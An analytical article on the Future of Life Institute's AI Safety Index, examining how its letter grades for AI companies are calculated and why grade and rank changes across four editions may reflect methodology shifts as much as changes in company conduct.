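# What changes in the FLI AI Safety Index grades show about AI companies' conduct

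## The index, its four editions and how the grades moved

The AI Safety Index is a report card for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes it about twice a year. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A+ to F in six areas of safety, and FLI averages those grades into one score and one letter. Four editions have appeared (December 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026), and no company has received an overall grade above C+ in any of them.

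Companies' grades rise and fall between editions of the index. Whether these changes show which companies are getting safer depends on what FLI wants from the index and how it produces the grades.

### Why FLI publishes it

FLI has given two reasons for publishing the index. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said on the web page for the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), that FLI wanted the public to have a clear picture of where AI labs stand on safety. In its two-page summary of the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI also argues that competition can reward companies for putting profit ahead of safety, and that a public grade gives them a reputational reason not to do so.

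To inform the public, an edition only has to describe the companies fairly at one moment, but the index can put pressure on companies only if one that behaves better can expect a better grade next time. FLI encourages that expectation by giving each company a list of steps that should raise its future scores.

Tegmark believes the pressure from the index is working. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios' story on the Summer 2026 edition, he said the effort was already affecting discussions inside companies and pointed out that more than half of them had answered FLI's questionnaire. This is decent evidence that companies pay attention to the index, but weaker evidence that they act on it.

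FLI is also an advocacy group. As Axios noted, it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral, the French developer that came last in Summer 2026, objected that the approach penalizes companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. Both points mainly concern whether a company deserves the grade it received. A consistent bias would lower the grades in every edition alike, so it would not affect most of the changes between editions.

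### How FLI makes an edition

FLI first chooses which companies to grade and which indicators to use. An indicator is a single item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. FLI's staff then search company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports, and send the companies a survey. They put what they find into grading sheets, one for each of the six subject areas, which FLI calls domains.

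In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the reviewers' sheet for Risk Assessment had a column for each company and a row for each kind of dangerous ability that a company might test for before releasing a model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a "yes" for cyberattacks and for biological risks. xAI's Grok 2 had a "no" in every row. The sheet ended with a box for the reviewer's letter grade and another for a short justification.

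Reviewers give each domain a single grade and do not grade its indicators separately. FLI supplies a scale for each domain. For Risk Assessment in 2024, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks along with outside verification, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the risk. FLI asked reviewers to grade against this fixed scale and not just rank the companies against one another, so over time a company can raise its grade without overtaking another, and every company's grade can fall at once. But reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator, so two reviewers can give different grades on the same evidence without either making a mistake.

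FLI then converts the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and takes the unweighted average of the six domain scores, according to the Summer 2025 web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). For example, Anthropic's first domain scores, in December 2024, were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, a C. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential.

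Each edition takes months to produce. For the Summer 2025 edition, FLI gathered evidence from March 24 to June 24, the reviewers graded until July 9, and FLI published the results on July 17.

The six domains have kept roughly the same subjects throughout, although FLI has renamed two of them since the first edition:

- Risk Assessment covers the tests a company actually runs to find dangerous abilities in its current models, and whether outsiders take part.
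- Current Harms covers how the models behave today, including their scores on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards hold up.
- Safety Frameworks covers a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if they appear.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
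- Information Sharing covers openness about products, risks and incidents, and in recent editions also the company's stance on AI regulation.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. The score therefore combines a company's stance on regulation and its openness about incidents with its laboratory tests for biological risk.

### The scores so far

The index began with six companies. FLI added DeepSeek in the second edition, Alibaba Cloud in the third and Mistral in the fourth, and has not dropped any. The figures below come from FLI's scorecards. Those for Winter 2025 are from that edition's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

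| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 11, 2024 | July 17, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
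| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai from Winter 2025) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's Summer 2026 grade is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as C in the scorecard but C+ in the results text, with the same score of 2.28 in both. FLI's current index page also lists C.

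In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) page still listed Summer 2026 as the latest edition. A fifth could be close, since FLI calls the index biannual and the third edition came out at the start of December 2025.

DeepSeek nearly tripled its score in under five months and then lost most of the gain. Zhipu AI's score fell by almost half, recovered to within a hundredth of a point of where it started, and fell again. Companies can change course quickly, but it would be odd for something like a governance structure or a research program to change and then change back within a year. This is a reason to suspect that part of the movement comes from how the index measures companies.

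The scores also tend to move together. Five of the six companies rose between the first and second editions, six of seven rose between the second and third, and seven of eight fell between the third and fourth. Nearly the whole industry may have grown more careful during 2025 and less careful in the first half of 2026, or the panel may have become more lenient and then stricter. The overall scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

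### How FLI and the press read the changes

The first edition could only show grades at one point in time. TIME reported in December 2024 that even Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, had received only a C. FLI had a broader aim by the second edition. In the full Summer 2025 report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), it called the index a practical tool for "tracking corporate behavior". FLI made a stronger claim in the Summer 2026 report, writing that it keeps its indicators largely stable so that it can follow each company's practices over time, "making both genuine progress and persistent gaps visible".

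The Summer 2026 scorecard has a row that FLI labels "Grade Trend (Winter 25)". It gives each company's previous letter grade and adds an arrow if the letter has changed. Meta's arrow points up, and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek point down. OpenAI has an arrow after losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and has none because its letter stayed the same.

Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.55 to 1.76 in the Summer 2025 edition, although the headline of FLI's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), sounds like a decline. OpenAI's score rose much more. Hardin attributed OpenAI's rise partly to better transparency, a publicly posted whistleblower policy, and the information it had shared with FLI for the index. An employee with a safety concern can use a published whistleblower policy, whereas answering FLI's survey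 mostly just gives the reviewers more information.

The next release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that the top performers had widened the gap. Among the seven companies that FLI graded in both 2025 editions, however, the gap narrowed, mostly because DeepSeek and Z.ai gained so much. The average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was 1.35 points above the average for the other four in the summer and 1.25 points above it in the winter. Cumming located the divide in three domains (risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing), but by letter grade the gap clearly widened only in safety frameworks. The release also reported that Current Harms scores were considerably lower than in earlier editions, and attributed much of the drop to incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain did fall sharply, from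 B to C-.

One of FLI's main findings for Summer 2026 was "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates". As evidence, FLI cited Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Axios and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the finding in almost the same terms. The scores moved in the same directions, with Meta gaining 0.22 points and xAI losing 0.52. But rank is a poor guide to either company's progress. Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the companies just above it had fallen below that mark. Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth to sixth even though its score went down. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI but fell only one place, and FLI's headline finding didn't mention it.

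The Axios headline about companies retreating from safety pledges rests on what the reviewers and FLI wrote about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their systems came near a danger threshold. Yet only Google DeepMind's Safety Frameworks grade fell, from C+ to C. OpenAI's did not change, Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. A reader who saw only the grades would have concluded that Anthropic and Meta had improved their commitments.

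### What can move a grade

Anthropic's governance grade is a similar case. In Summer 2025 it was an A-, and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company was to publish its full whistleblowing policy. By Summer 2026 Anthropic had done so, and the institute counted it as one of only two companies with a published policy, but its governance grade had fallen to a B. Publishing the policy may well have helped the grade and been outweighed by something else, but the letter grade doesn't show what that was.

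A company's grade can change for several reasons. The company may have changed its conduct, which is what most readers take a grade change to mean. FLI may have changed the indicators, so that reviewers were grading somewhat different things under the same domain heading. The evidence may have changed while the conduct stayed the same, for instance because the company answered the survey for the first time or because a news story broke shortly before FLI stopped collecting evidence. Different people may have done the grading, or the same people may have become stricter. Some grades also change because a small difference in the average score moves it across a grade boundary.

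These causes can act together or cancel out, so a company's conduct may also have changed when its grade has not. Anthropic's overall score has stayed within 0.03 points across the last three editions. During that period, the company published its whistleblowing policy and weakened its pledge to pause.

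## How scores become letters, and how small a change can move one

In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI's grade lost its plus after its score fell very slightly, while all six of Anthropic's domain letter grades changed but its overall score barely did. Both results follow from how FLI calculates a score from the reviewers' grades and converts that score into a letter.

### From the reviewers' letters to one score

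FLI uses the American grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Neighboring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, except for D- and F, which are 0.7 apart. A reviewer's choice between D- and F therefore changes the score more than twice as much as a choice between C and C+.

Suppose four reviewers give a company a B, a B-, a C+ and a C in one domain. Those letters convert to 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, which average 2.5, the company's score for that domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of six such domain scores, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's 2.13.

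FLI published its domain scores as numbers in the first three editions. Averaging each company's domain scores reproduces 19 of the 21 overall scores in those editions. The two exceptions are in the 2024 report, where Zhipu AI's domain scores average 1.125 but its printed score is 1.11, and Meta's average 0.667 but its printed score is 0.65. These differences are slightly too large to come from rounding, but neither would change a letter grade.

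Each domain counts for a sixth of a company's overall score no matter how many reviewers grade it, and not every reviewer grades every domain. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain. With three reviewers, each one's grade in a domain makes up an eighteenth of the overall score, and raising that grade by one step adds about 0.02 points. If all seven members of the Summer 2026 panel graded a domain, the same step would add less than 0.01.

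### From the score back to a letter

Most scores fall between two values on the scale. FLI appears to round them down, so a company gets a C+ if its score is at least 2.3 but below 2.7. FLI calls the values on its scale "grade boundaries", which suggests this rule, but it doesn't state the rule in its descriptions of the grading process.

The published figures strongly support the inference that FLI rounds scores down. The four scorecards pair 30 overall scores with letters, and the domain tables of the first three editions add another 126 pairs. Rounding down gives the published letter in all 156. Rounding to the nearest value would give a higher letter for 15 of the 30 overall scores. Anthropic's last three scores (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66) would each have been a B-, so FLI could not have reported that no company has scored above a C+.

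The rule also helps with two places where FLI printed conflicting letters:

- For OpenAI's 2.28 in Summer 2026, the rule gives the C in the scorecard. In Winter 2025 Google DeepMind had exactly the same score in Information Sharing, and FLI gave it a C. The C+ in the results text is probably a slip.
- DeepSeek's Current Harms grade in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 report is a D in the scorecard but a D- in the domain table, next to a score of 0.85. The D- fits the rule.

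The scale on the Future of Life Institute's web page for Summer 2026 has only five values, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, so it doesn't include a C+. It is probably a shortened version of the scale in the reports, since the two agree on the whole letters. The reviewers must have used plus or minus grades in at least the first edition. xAI scored 0.35 in Safety Frameworks in that edition, and a panel of seven or fewer could not reach that average with whole letters alone.

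### OpenAI's lost plus

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, dropping below the 2.30 boundary for a C+. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11 between the same editions, almost four times as much, but its grade stayed at D- because it started further from a boundary.

OpenAI would have kept its C+ if reviewers had graded it slightly higher. If only three reviewers graded some domain, a grade one step higher from one of them might have been enough. If seven reviewers graded every domain, it would have taken two or three such steps among 42 grades. The difference is so small that OpenAI's overall grade is best treated as unchanged between these editions, despite the arrow in the scorecard.

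OpenAI's case is unusual, though. Companies' overall scores have changed 21 times from one edition to the next, and the letter changed in 15 of those cases. Apart from OpenAI's 0.03, the smallest score change among the 15 was 0.21. So the boundaries explain very few of the letter changes so far. The rest must come from what the companies did or from how FLI and its reviewers measured it.

### What each domain contributes

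Since the overall score is a plain average, it is easy to divide a change in it among the domains:

contribution of a domain = (new domain score − old domain score) ÷ 6

The six domain contributions add up to the change in the overall score. FLI published numeric domain scores in both editions, so OpenAI's rise from 2.10 to 2.31 during 2025 can be broken down by domain. Its Current Harms score fell from 3.00 to 1.77, which took 0.205 points off its overall score. Governance & Accountability added 0.14, Risk Assessment 0.133, Safety Frameworks 0.092 and Existential Safety 0.055, and Information Sharing did not change. The sum is a gain of about 0.21, which moved OpenAI up a letter despite the drop in Current Harms.

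For Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for the domains, so each domain's exact contribution to the change in a company's overall score is unknown, but the rounding rule limits it to a range. For example, Anthropic's C+ in Risk Assessment means a score from 2.30 to just under 2.70. Its Winter 2025 score in that domain was 3.18, so it lost between 0.48 and 0.88 points. Dividing by six gives a contribution between −0.147 and −0.080. The table gives these ranges for every domain of the two leading companies.

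| Domain | Anthropic, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Summer 2026 | Contribution | OpenAI, Winter 2025 | OpenAI, Summer 2026 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 3.18 (B) | C+ | −0.147 to −0.080 | 3.00 (B) | C+ | −0.117 to −0.050 |
| Current Harms | 2.43 (C+) | B- | +0.045 to +0.095 | 1.77 (C-) | C | +0.038 to +0.088 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.65 (C+) | B- | +0.008 to +0.058 | 2.55 (C+) | C+ | −0.042 to +0.025 |
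| Existential Safety | 1.22 (D) | D+ | +0.013 to +0.080 | 1.00 (D) | D+ | +0.050 to +0.117 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2.82 (B-) | B | +0.030 to +0.080 | 2.54 (C+) | C | −0.090 to −0.040 |
| Information Sharing | 3.74 (A-) | B+ | −0.073 to −0.007 | 3.00 (B) | B- | −0.050 to 0 |

All six of Anthropic's letters changed, four upward and two downward, yet its overall score only went from 2.67 to 2.66. The four rises must have added at least 0.10 points in total, so the two declines must have removed at least 0.11. The declines cannot have removed more than 0.22, so the rises added at most about 0.21. Anthropic's overall score stayed stable because gains elsewhere roughly offset a substantial fall in Risk Assessment. Readers who care mainly about whether Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities could not see that fall from its overall grade of C+.

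The limits also show which of Anthropic's letter changes deserve attention. Two of them look equally real in the scorecard, but the Risk Assessment score fell by at least 0.48 points, while the Safety Frameworks score may have risen by as little as 0.05, from 2.65 to the 2.70 needed for a B-.

OpenAI's domain scores changed about as much as Anthropic's. They rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety and fell in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing. OpenAI kept its C+ in Safety Frameworks, but its score there could be anywhere from 0.25 points lower to almost 0.15 points higher than before.

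An unchanged F can mask an even larger change in score, because it covers every score below 0.7. DeepSeek's Safety Frameworks score rose from 0 to 0.55 during 2025, but its grade was F both times. The rise still added 0.09 points to its overall score.

If a reader has only letters for both editions, the possible size of a change is much less certain. A rise from C+ to B- could be as small as 2.69 to 2.70 or as large as 2.30 to 2.99. Unless FLI releases the missing numbers, anyone comparing the fifth edition with Summer 2026 will have only letters for at least one of the two sets of domain scores.

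The best grade in Existential Safety rose by one step, from a D in Winter 2025 to a D+ in Summer 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI share the D+ in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scorecard, and Anthropic needed only 0.08 more points to reach it. FLI's own summary makes the rise look like two steps, because FLI reported in Winter 2025 that no company had scored above a D, and in Summer 2026 that "No company exceeds C-".

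### Why a change of rank is weaker evidence

A company's rank depends on other companies' grades as well as its own, so it can change when the company's score barely does. Zhipu AI came fourth in December 2024 with 1.11 points and fifth in Winter 2025 with 1.12, because xAI had overtaken it. Its score then fell by 0.24 points, but it remained fifth.

How far a company moves in the ranking also depends on how close the scores around it are. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. Meta, in sixth, was 0.07 points behind xAI, so a very small gain could have lifted it two places. Google DeepMind, by contrast, finished third in Summer 2026, 0.69 points ahead of Meta. It could lose more than half a point next time and still come third, as long as Meta's score stayed the same.

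Ranks can also mislead within a single domain. FLI reported that OpenAI "now leads in Risk Assessment", and credited its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. OpenAI may well have the best testing program of the nine companies, but it took the lead because Anthropic's score fell further than its own. OpenAI's grade in the domain dropped from a B to a C+, a loss of at least 0.30 points.

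An advantage of rank is that it stays the same if reviewers become stricter with every company by the same amount, even though all the scores fall. A reader can get this benefit without the drawbacks of rank by comparing a company's change in score with the average change across the companies graded in both editions.

### The bonus that FLI dropped

A bonus for smaller companies also affects comparisons between the December 2024 scores and later editions. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that it would add a third of a grade step to the averages of the two smaller firms, xAI and Zhipu AI, after the grading. It argued that more capable systems probably pose more risk, so the leading and larger companies should meet a higher standard. FLI later dropped the bonus for simplicity but kept a separate penalty for companies that did not engage with its survey.

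FLI said dropping the bonus did not change the ranking. This is true if the bonus was a third of a grade step, or about 0.1 points, because Zhipu AI would have risen from 1.11 to about 1.2 and stayed behind OpenAI's 1.32. But in its account of the grading process, FLI described the bonus as "1/3 extra point". A third of a point would have raised Zhipu AI to 1.44, putting it third, ahead of OpenAI. It would also have raised Zhipu AI's grade from D to D+ and xAI's from D- to D.

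The promised bonus may have influenced the grades even though FLI never applied it. Reviewers who expected FLI to adjust for company size had a reason not to do so themselves, so nobody may have done it. xAI's and Zhipu AI's first scores would then be somewhat lower than the reviewers intended. This would make xAI's gain of 0.48 points in the next edition look too large and Zhipu AI's loss of 0.49 look too small. An effect of 0.1 points would leave most of both changes unexplained, but an effect of a third of a point could account for more than half of xAI's gain.

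## Changes in the indicators and domains

FLI rebuilt much of the index between the first and second editions and has changed it far less since, so the December 2024 scores are hard to compare with later ones, especially in the two domains that cover governance and openness. Those two domains account for all of Anthropic's gain in Summer 2025, as its scores in the other domains fell on balance, and for about half of OpenAI's gain.

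### How many indicators each domain has had

The index has always had six domains. FLI shortened "Existential Safety Strategy" to "Existential Safety" after the first edition without changing much else about the domain. It also renamed "Transparency & Communication" to "Information Sharing" and replaced most of that domain's contents.

| Domain | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
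|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Safety Frameworks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance & Accountability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Information Sharing | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The full Summer 2025 report lists 33 indicators, but the two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34. FLI repeated the higher number in Winter 2025, when it wrote that it had kept 32 of 34 indicators. The Summer total must have been 33, because FLI then removed two indicators, added four and ended up with 35. The wrong number may have come from the company survey, which had 34 questions.

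The Current Harms domain again has nine indicators, as it did in the first edition, but only five of them are the same.

### What FLI rebuilt after the first edition

Of the 42 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's first edition, 16 have a clear successor in the Summer 2025 edition. FLI regrouped another eight, all in Safety Frameworks, into four broader ones. The remaining 18 are no longer separate indicators, though other indicators probably cover parts of some of them. A company's mission statement, for example, would now fit under "Company Structure & Mandate".

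In Risk Assessment, FLI replaced two indicators: access for outside researchers after a model's release, and risk forecasts made before training. One replacement was elicitation, or how hard testers try to bring out a model's full abilities, which had been a single row under dangerous capability tests in the first edition. The other was independent review of a company's own safety tests. No company had commissioned such a review by Summer 2025, so this indicator counted against all of them.

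For the Safety Frameworks domain, FLI adopted the categories of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. This change removed the separate indicator for companies' promises to pause development. Reviewers continued to discuss those promises, and their criticism was strongest in Summer 2026.

The Existential Safety domain changed least. FLI dropped an indicator on companies' capability goals and added one on how they monitor and control their own models during internal use.

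FLI cut the Governance & Accountability domain from ten indicators to five, removing those on boards, leadership, partnerships, internal review and compliance with public commitments, among others. Whistleblowing went from one of the ten indicators to three of the five, and since Winter 2025 it has been three of four. Anthropic got an A- in the domain in Summer 2025 even though it had no public whistleblowing policy, so reviewers must have given more weight to its legal structure and its position on regulation.

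The biggest change was in Information Sharing, which shifted from largely covering what companies told politicians and the public to largely covering which documents they released. The 2024 version covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, a transparency rating from Stanford, and openness about safety tests. Only the leaders' statements stayed in the domain. FLI added indicators for whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how its models should behave. It also added indicators for incident reporting, participation in a G7 reporting scheme, and answering FLI's survey.

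FLI has been open about this change, describing the Summer 2025 list as "improved". It has claimed to keep the indicators stable only since Winter 2025, and those claims are largely accurate. It kept 31 of 33 indicators in Winter 2025 and all 35 in Summer 2026.

### The lobbying indicator moved twice

In December 2024, a company's lobbying on safety rules counted toward Transparency & Communication. FLI moved it to Governance & Accountability in Summer 2025, and then to Information Sharing in Winter 2025 under the name "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations".

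These moves seem to have affected the Governance grades. Lobbying counted toward Governance only in the Summer 2025 edition, and the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers treated it as a significant factor. The reviewers credited Anthropic and xAI for supporting regulation, including California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. They marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against such laws.

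| Company | Reviewers' view of its lobbying, Summer 2025 | Governance grade, December 2024 | Summer 2025 (lobbying included) | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favorable | C+ | A- | B- |
| xAI | Favorable | F | C- | D |
| OpenAI | Unfavorable | D+ | C- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Unfavorable | D+ | D | C- |
| Meta | Unfavorable | D- | D- | D |

Anthropic and xAI each gained 1.28 points when the index added lobbying to the domain, and both lost points when the index removed it. The other three companies gained little or lost points when lobbying was added, and all three gained points when it was removed.

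xAI's case is especially telling because its support for SB 1047 wasn't new. Reviewers had already praised it under Transparency & Communication in December 2024. In Summer 2025 the same position helped xAI in a different domain, and its Governance score more than tripled.

FLI also replaced most of the other governance indicators when it added lobbying. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind told FLI more about its whistleblowing policy, which probably helped its grade. Anthropic did the same, and FLI listed this as an improvement in governance, but Anthropic's Governance score fell by 0.88 points in the same edition. The removal of lobbying is a likely reason for at least part of that fall.

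Because every domain counts equally, moving an indicator to a domain with a different number of indicators can change its share of the overall score. If the indicators within each domain had equal weights, lobbying would have made up a fifth of Governance in Summer 2025, and so a thirtieth of the overall score. As one of ten indicators in Information Sharing, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall score.

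The boundary between the two domains is also unclear. FLI's description of Governance & Accountability still mentions companies' "public and legislative messaging", so a reviewer could reasonably keep counting lobbying under that domain.

### Military use left and came back

Military use was one of the ten governance indicators in December 2024. FLI left it out of both 2025 lists, then brought the subject back in Summer 2026 as "Military Use of AI" in the Current Harms domain. The other new indicator in that domain, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", covers publicly reported harms and how the company dealt with them.

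According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Two of the four editions had no indicator for this. A reviewer who relied on the grading sheets would have seen all the reversals at once in Summer 2026.

The grades show little sign that adding the two new indicators lowered them, though. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose Current Harms grade rose from C+ to B-. Among the eight companies graded in both editions, four had higher Current Harms grades, two had lower ones and two had the same. Both indicators mostly give a company ways to lose points, so most grades would probably have fallen if reviewers had given the indicators much weight and had not considered these matters before.

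Some reviewers may have considered incidents, at least, before 2026, so adding an indicator for them that year may partly have made an existing practice official. In Winter 2025, FLI was already urging OpenAI to do more to prevent AI psychosis and suicide. FLI's press release for that edition also attributed much of the drop in Current Harms scores to incidents involving ChatGPT, although the full report attributed the low scores to poor benchmark results, weak robustness and the use of customers' data for training.

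### The commitments added in Winter 2025

In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute added three indicators to Information Sharing that record whether a company has signed or endorsed something:

- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act.
- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, include a pledge to write a safety framework.
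- The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

Two of the ten indicators in the domain concern a company's cooperation with FLI or its agreement with FLI's position. One is for answering FLI's survey, and the other is for the Superintelligence Statement, which FLI issued. A developer's position on superintelligence is reasonable to ask about, but the statement fits poorly in a domain about sharing information, because a company can be very open about its products and still oppose a ban. The effect on scores is probably small. If all ten indicators had equal weight, the difference between an A+ and an F on the statement would change the overall score by about 0.07 points.

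Another problem with the Seoul indicator is that it could raise a company's grade without the company doing anything new. All six companies in the first edition had already signed the Seoul commitments when that edition came out, so the new indicator gave them credit in late 2025 for a promise they had made in 2024.

The same promise can also count twice. In Summer 2026, reviewers gave companies without a published safety framework some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing relevant commitments.

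### Why the effect of a new indicator can't be calculated

Suppose a reviewer gives a new indicator a share *w* of the domain grade and would grade the company *s* on that indicator alone. If the reviewer shrinks the other weights in proportion, then:

change in the domain grade = *w* × (*s* − old domain grade)

Neither *w* nor *s* is known, because reviewers submit only one letter grade per domain. The Future of Life Institute gives them "full flexibility" in choosing the weights, so *w* can be anything from zero to one and can differ between reviewers.

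FLI's rules allow reviewers to count military use as an equal one-ninth share of the Current Harms grade or as half of it, and this choice affects how much a low grade for military use reduces a company's score. Anthropic scored 2.43 in this domain in Winter 2025. If every reviewer had given it an F for military use and counted that as one ninth of the grade, its domain score would have been 0.27 points lower and its overall score 0.045 points lower. If they had counted it as half the grade, the losses would have been about 1.2 points and 0.2 points.

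The formula also assumes that reviewers ignored a subject before it became an indicator. That may be wrong for incidents, because FLI's 2024 instructions told reviewers they could use information from outside the grading sheets. Reviewers can also consider a subject after its indicator is removed. FLI dropped its carbon indicator after the first edition, but a Winter 2025 reviewer still criticized companies under Risk Assessment for not assessing environmental risks.

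One reviewer said in Summer 2025 that they had emphasized risk treatment and governance within Safety Frameworks because understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. FLI acknowledges that letting reviewers choose the weights is in tension with consistency.

### What the letters are supposed to mean

A grade of B would mean the same thing in every edition, even with different indicators, if FLI kept the same descriptions of what each letter requires and reviewers followed them closely. FLI calls its grading scales absolute standards in all four editions, and it mentions no change in their wording when describing its methods. But several grades are hard to reconcile with the 2024 descriptions.

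In 2024, a B in Risk Assessment required very rigorous tests in all risk domains, with some form of external assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a B in Winter 2025, although FLI reported in the same edition that companies' assessments were narrow in scope and that none of the companies had a truly independent review of its safety tests. That sounds closer to the 2024 description of a C, a serious effort with notable limitations. Both companies got a C+ in Summer 2026, which fits the 2024 descriptions better.

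Safety Frameworks raises the same question. The 2024 scale was:

- A: The framework rigorously guarantees that risks stay socially acceptable, and outsiders can reliably enforce it.
- B: It protects society from unacceptable risk with a high degree of confidence, under robust external oversight.
- C: It will probably protect society, and some external oversight encourages compliance.
- D: It might protect society, or the company is still developing it.
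- F: The company has no plan for a framework, or its framework can't prevent unacceptable risk.

Anthropic's B- in Summer 2026 is generous by this standard, because reviewers criticized the company for retreating from its promise to pause and found independent oversight weak across the industry.

Reviewers also departed from the scale in the first edition, but by giving lower grades than it called for. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had promised frameworks but had not published them, which matches the scale's description of a D. Each company scored 0.35, so at least half of the reviewers must have given it an F.

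FLI may have reworded the scales, or reviewers may have treated them as rough guides (FLI called the 2024 rubrics "rough"). Either way, the same letter may not reflect the same standard of safety in two editions.

Since Winter 2025, the grading sheets have also shown which parts of the EU Code of Practice are relevant to each domain. In Summer 2026, FLI added state laws from California, New York and Illinois. FLI stresses that the code and the laws are context and do not set grading thresholds. Reviewers nevertheless compared companies with the EU code in Winter 2025 and found that they fell short of its standards for independent oversight. Such a comparison could lead a reviewer to grade more strictly even if the rubric stayed the same.

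### Where the Summer 2025 gains came from

Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51 points between December 2024 and Summer 2025, and OpenAI's rose by 0.78. The table shows how much each domain contributed to these gains, which is one sixth of the change in that domain's score.

| Domain | Anthropic: change in domain score | Anthropic: contribution | OpenAI: change in domain score | OpenAI: contribution |
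|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | −0.17 | −0.028 | +0.10 | +0.017 |
| Current Harms | −0.03 | −0.005 | +1.32 | +0.220 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.48 | +0.080 | +1.10 | +0.183 |
| Existential Safety | −0.57 | −0.095 | −0.26 | −0.043 |
| Governance & Accountability | +1.28 | +0.213 | +0.27 | +0.045 |
| Information Sharing | +2.07 | +0.345 | +2.12 | +0.353 |
| Total | | +0.510 | | +0.775 |

Governance and Information Sharing, the two most heavily rebuilt domains, together added 0.56 points to Anthropic's score, while its other four domains combined lowered it by about 0.05. OpenAI's gain was broader. Information Sharing contributed 0.35 points, nearly half of the total, and Current Harms and Safety Frameworks together added 0.40.

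This doesn't prove that the new indicators caused the gains, because a company can improve its conduct while FLI is changing what it measures. OpenAI, for instance, had published its whistleblowing policy, and reviewers praised its detailed specification of how its models should behave.

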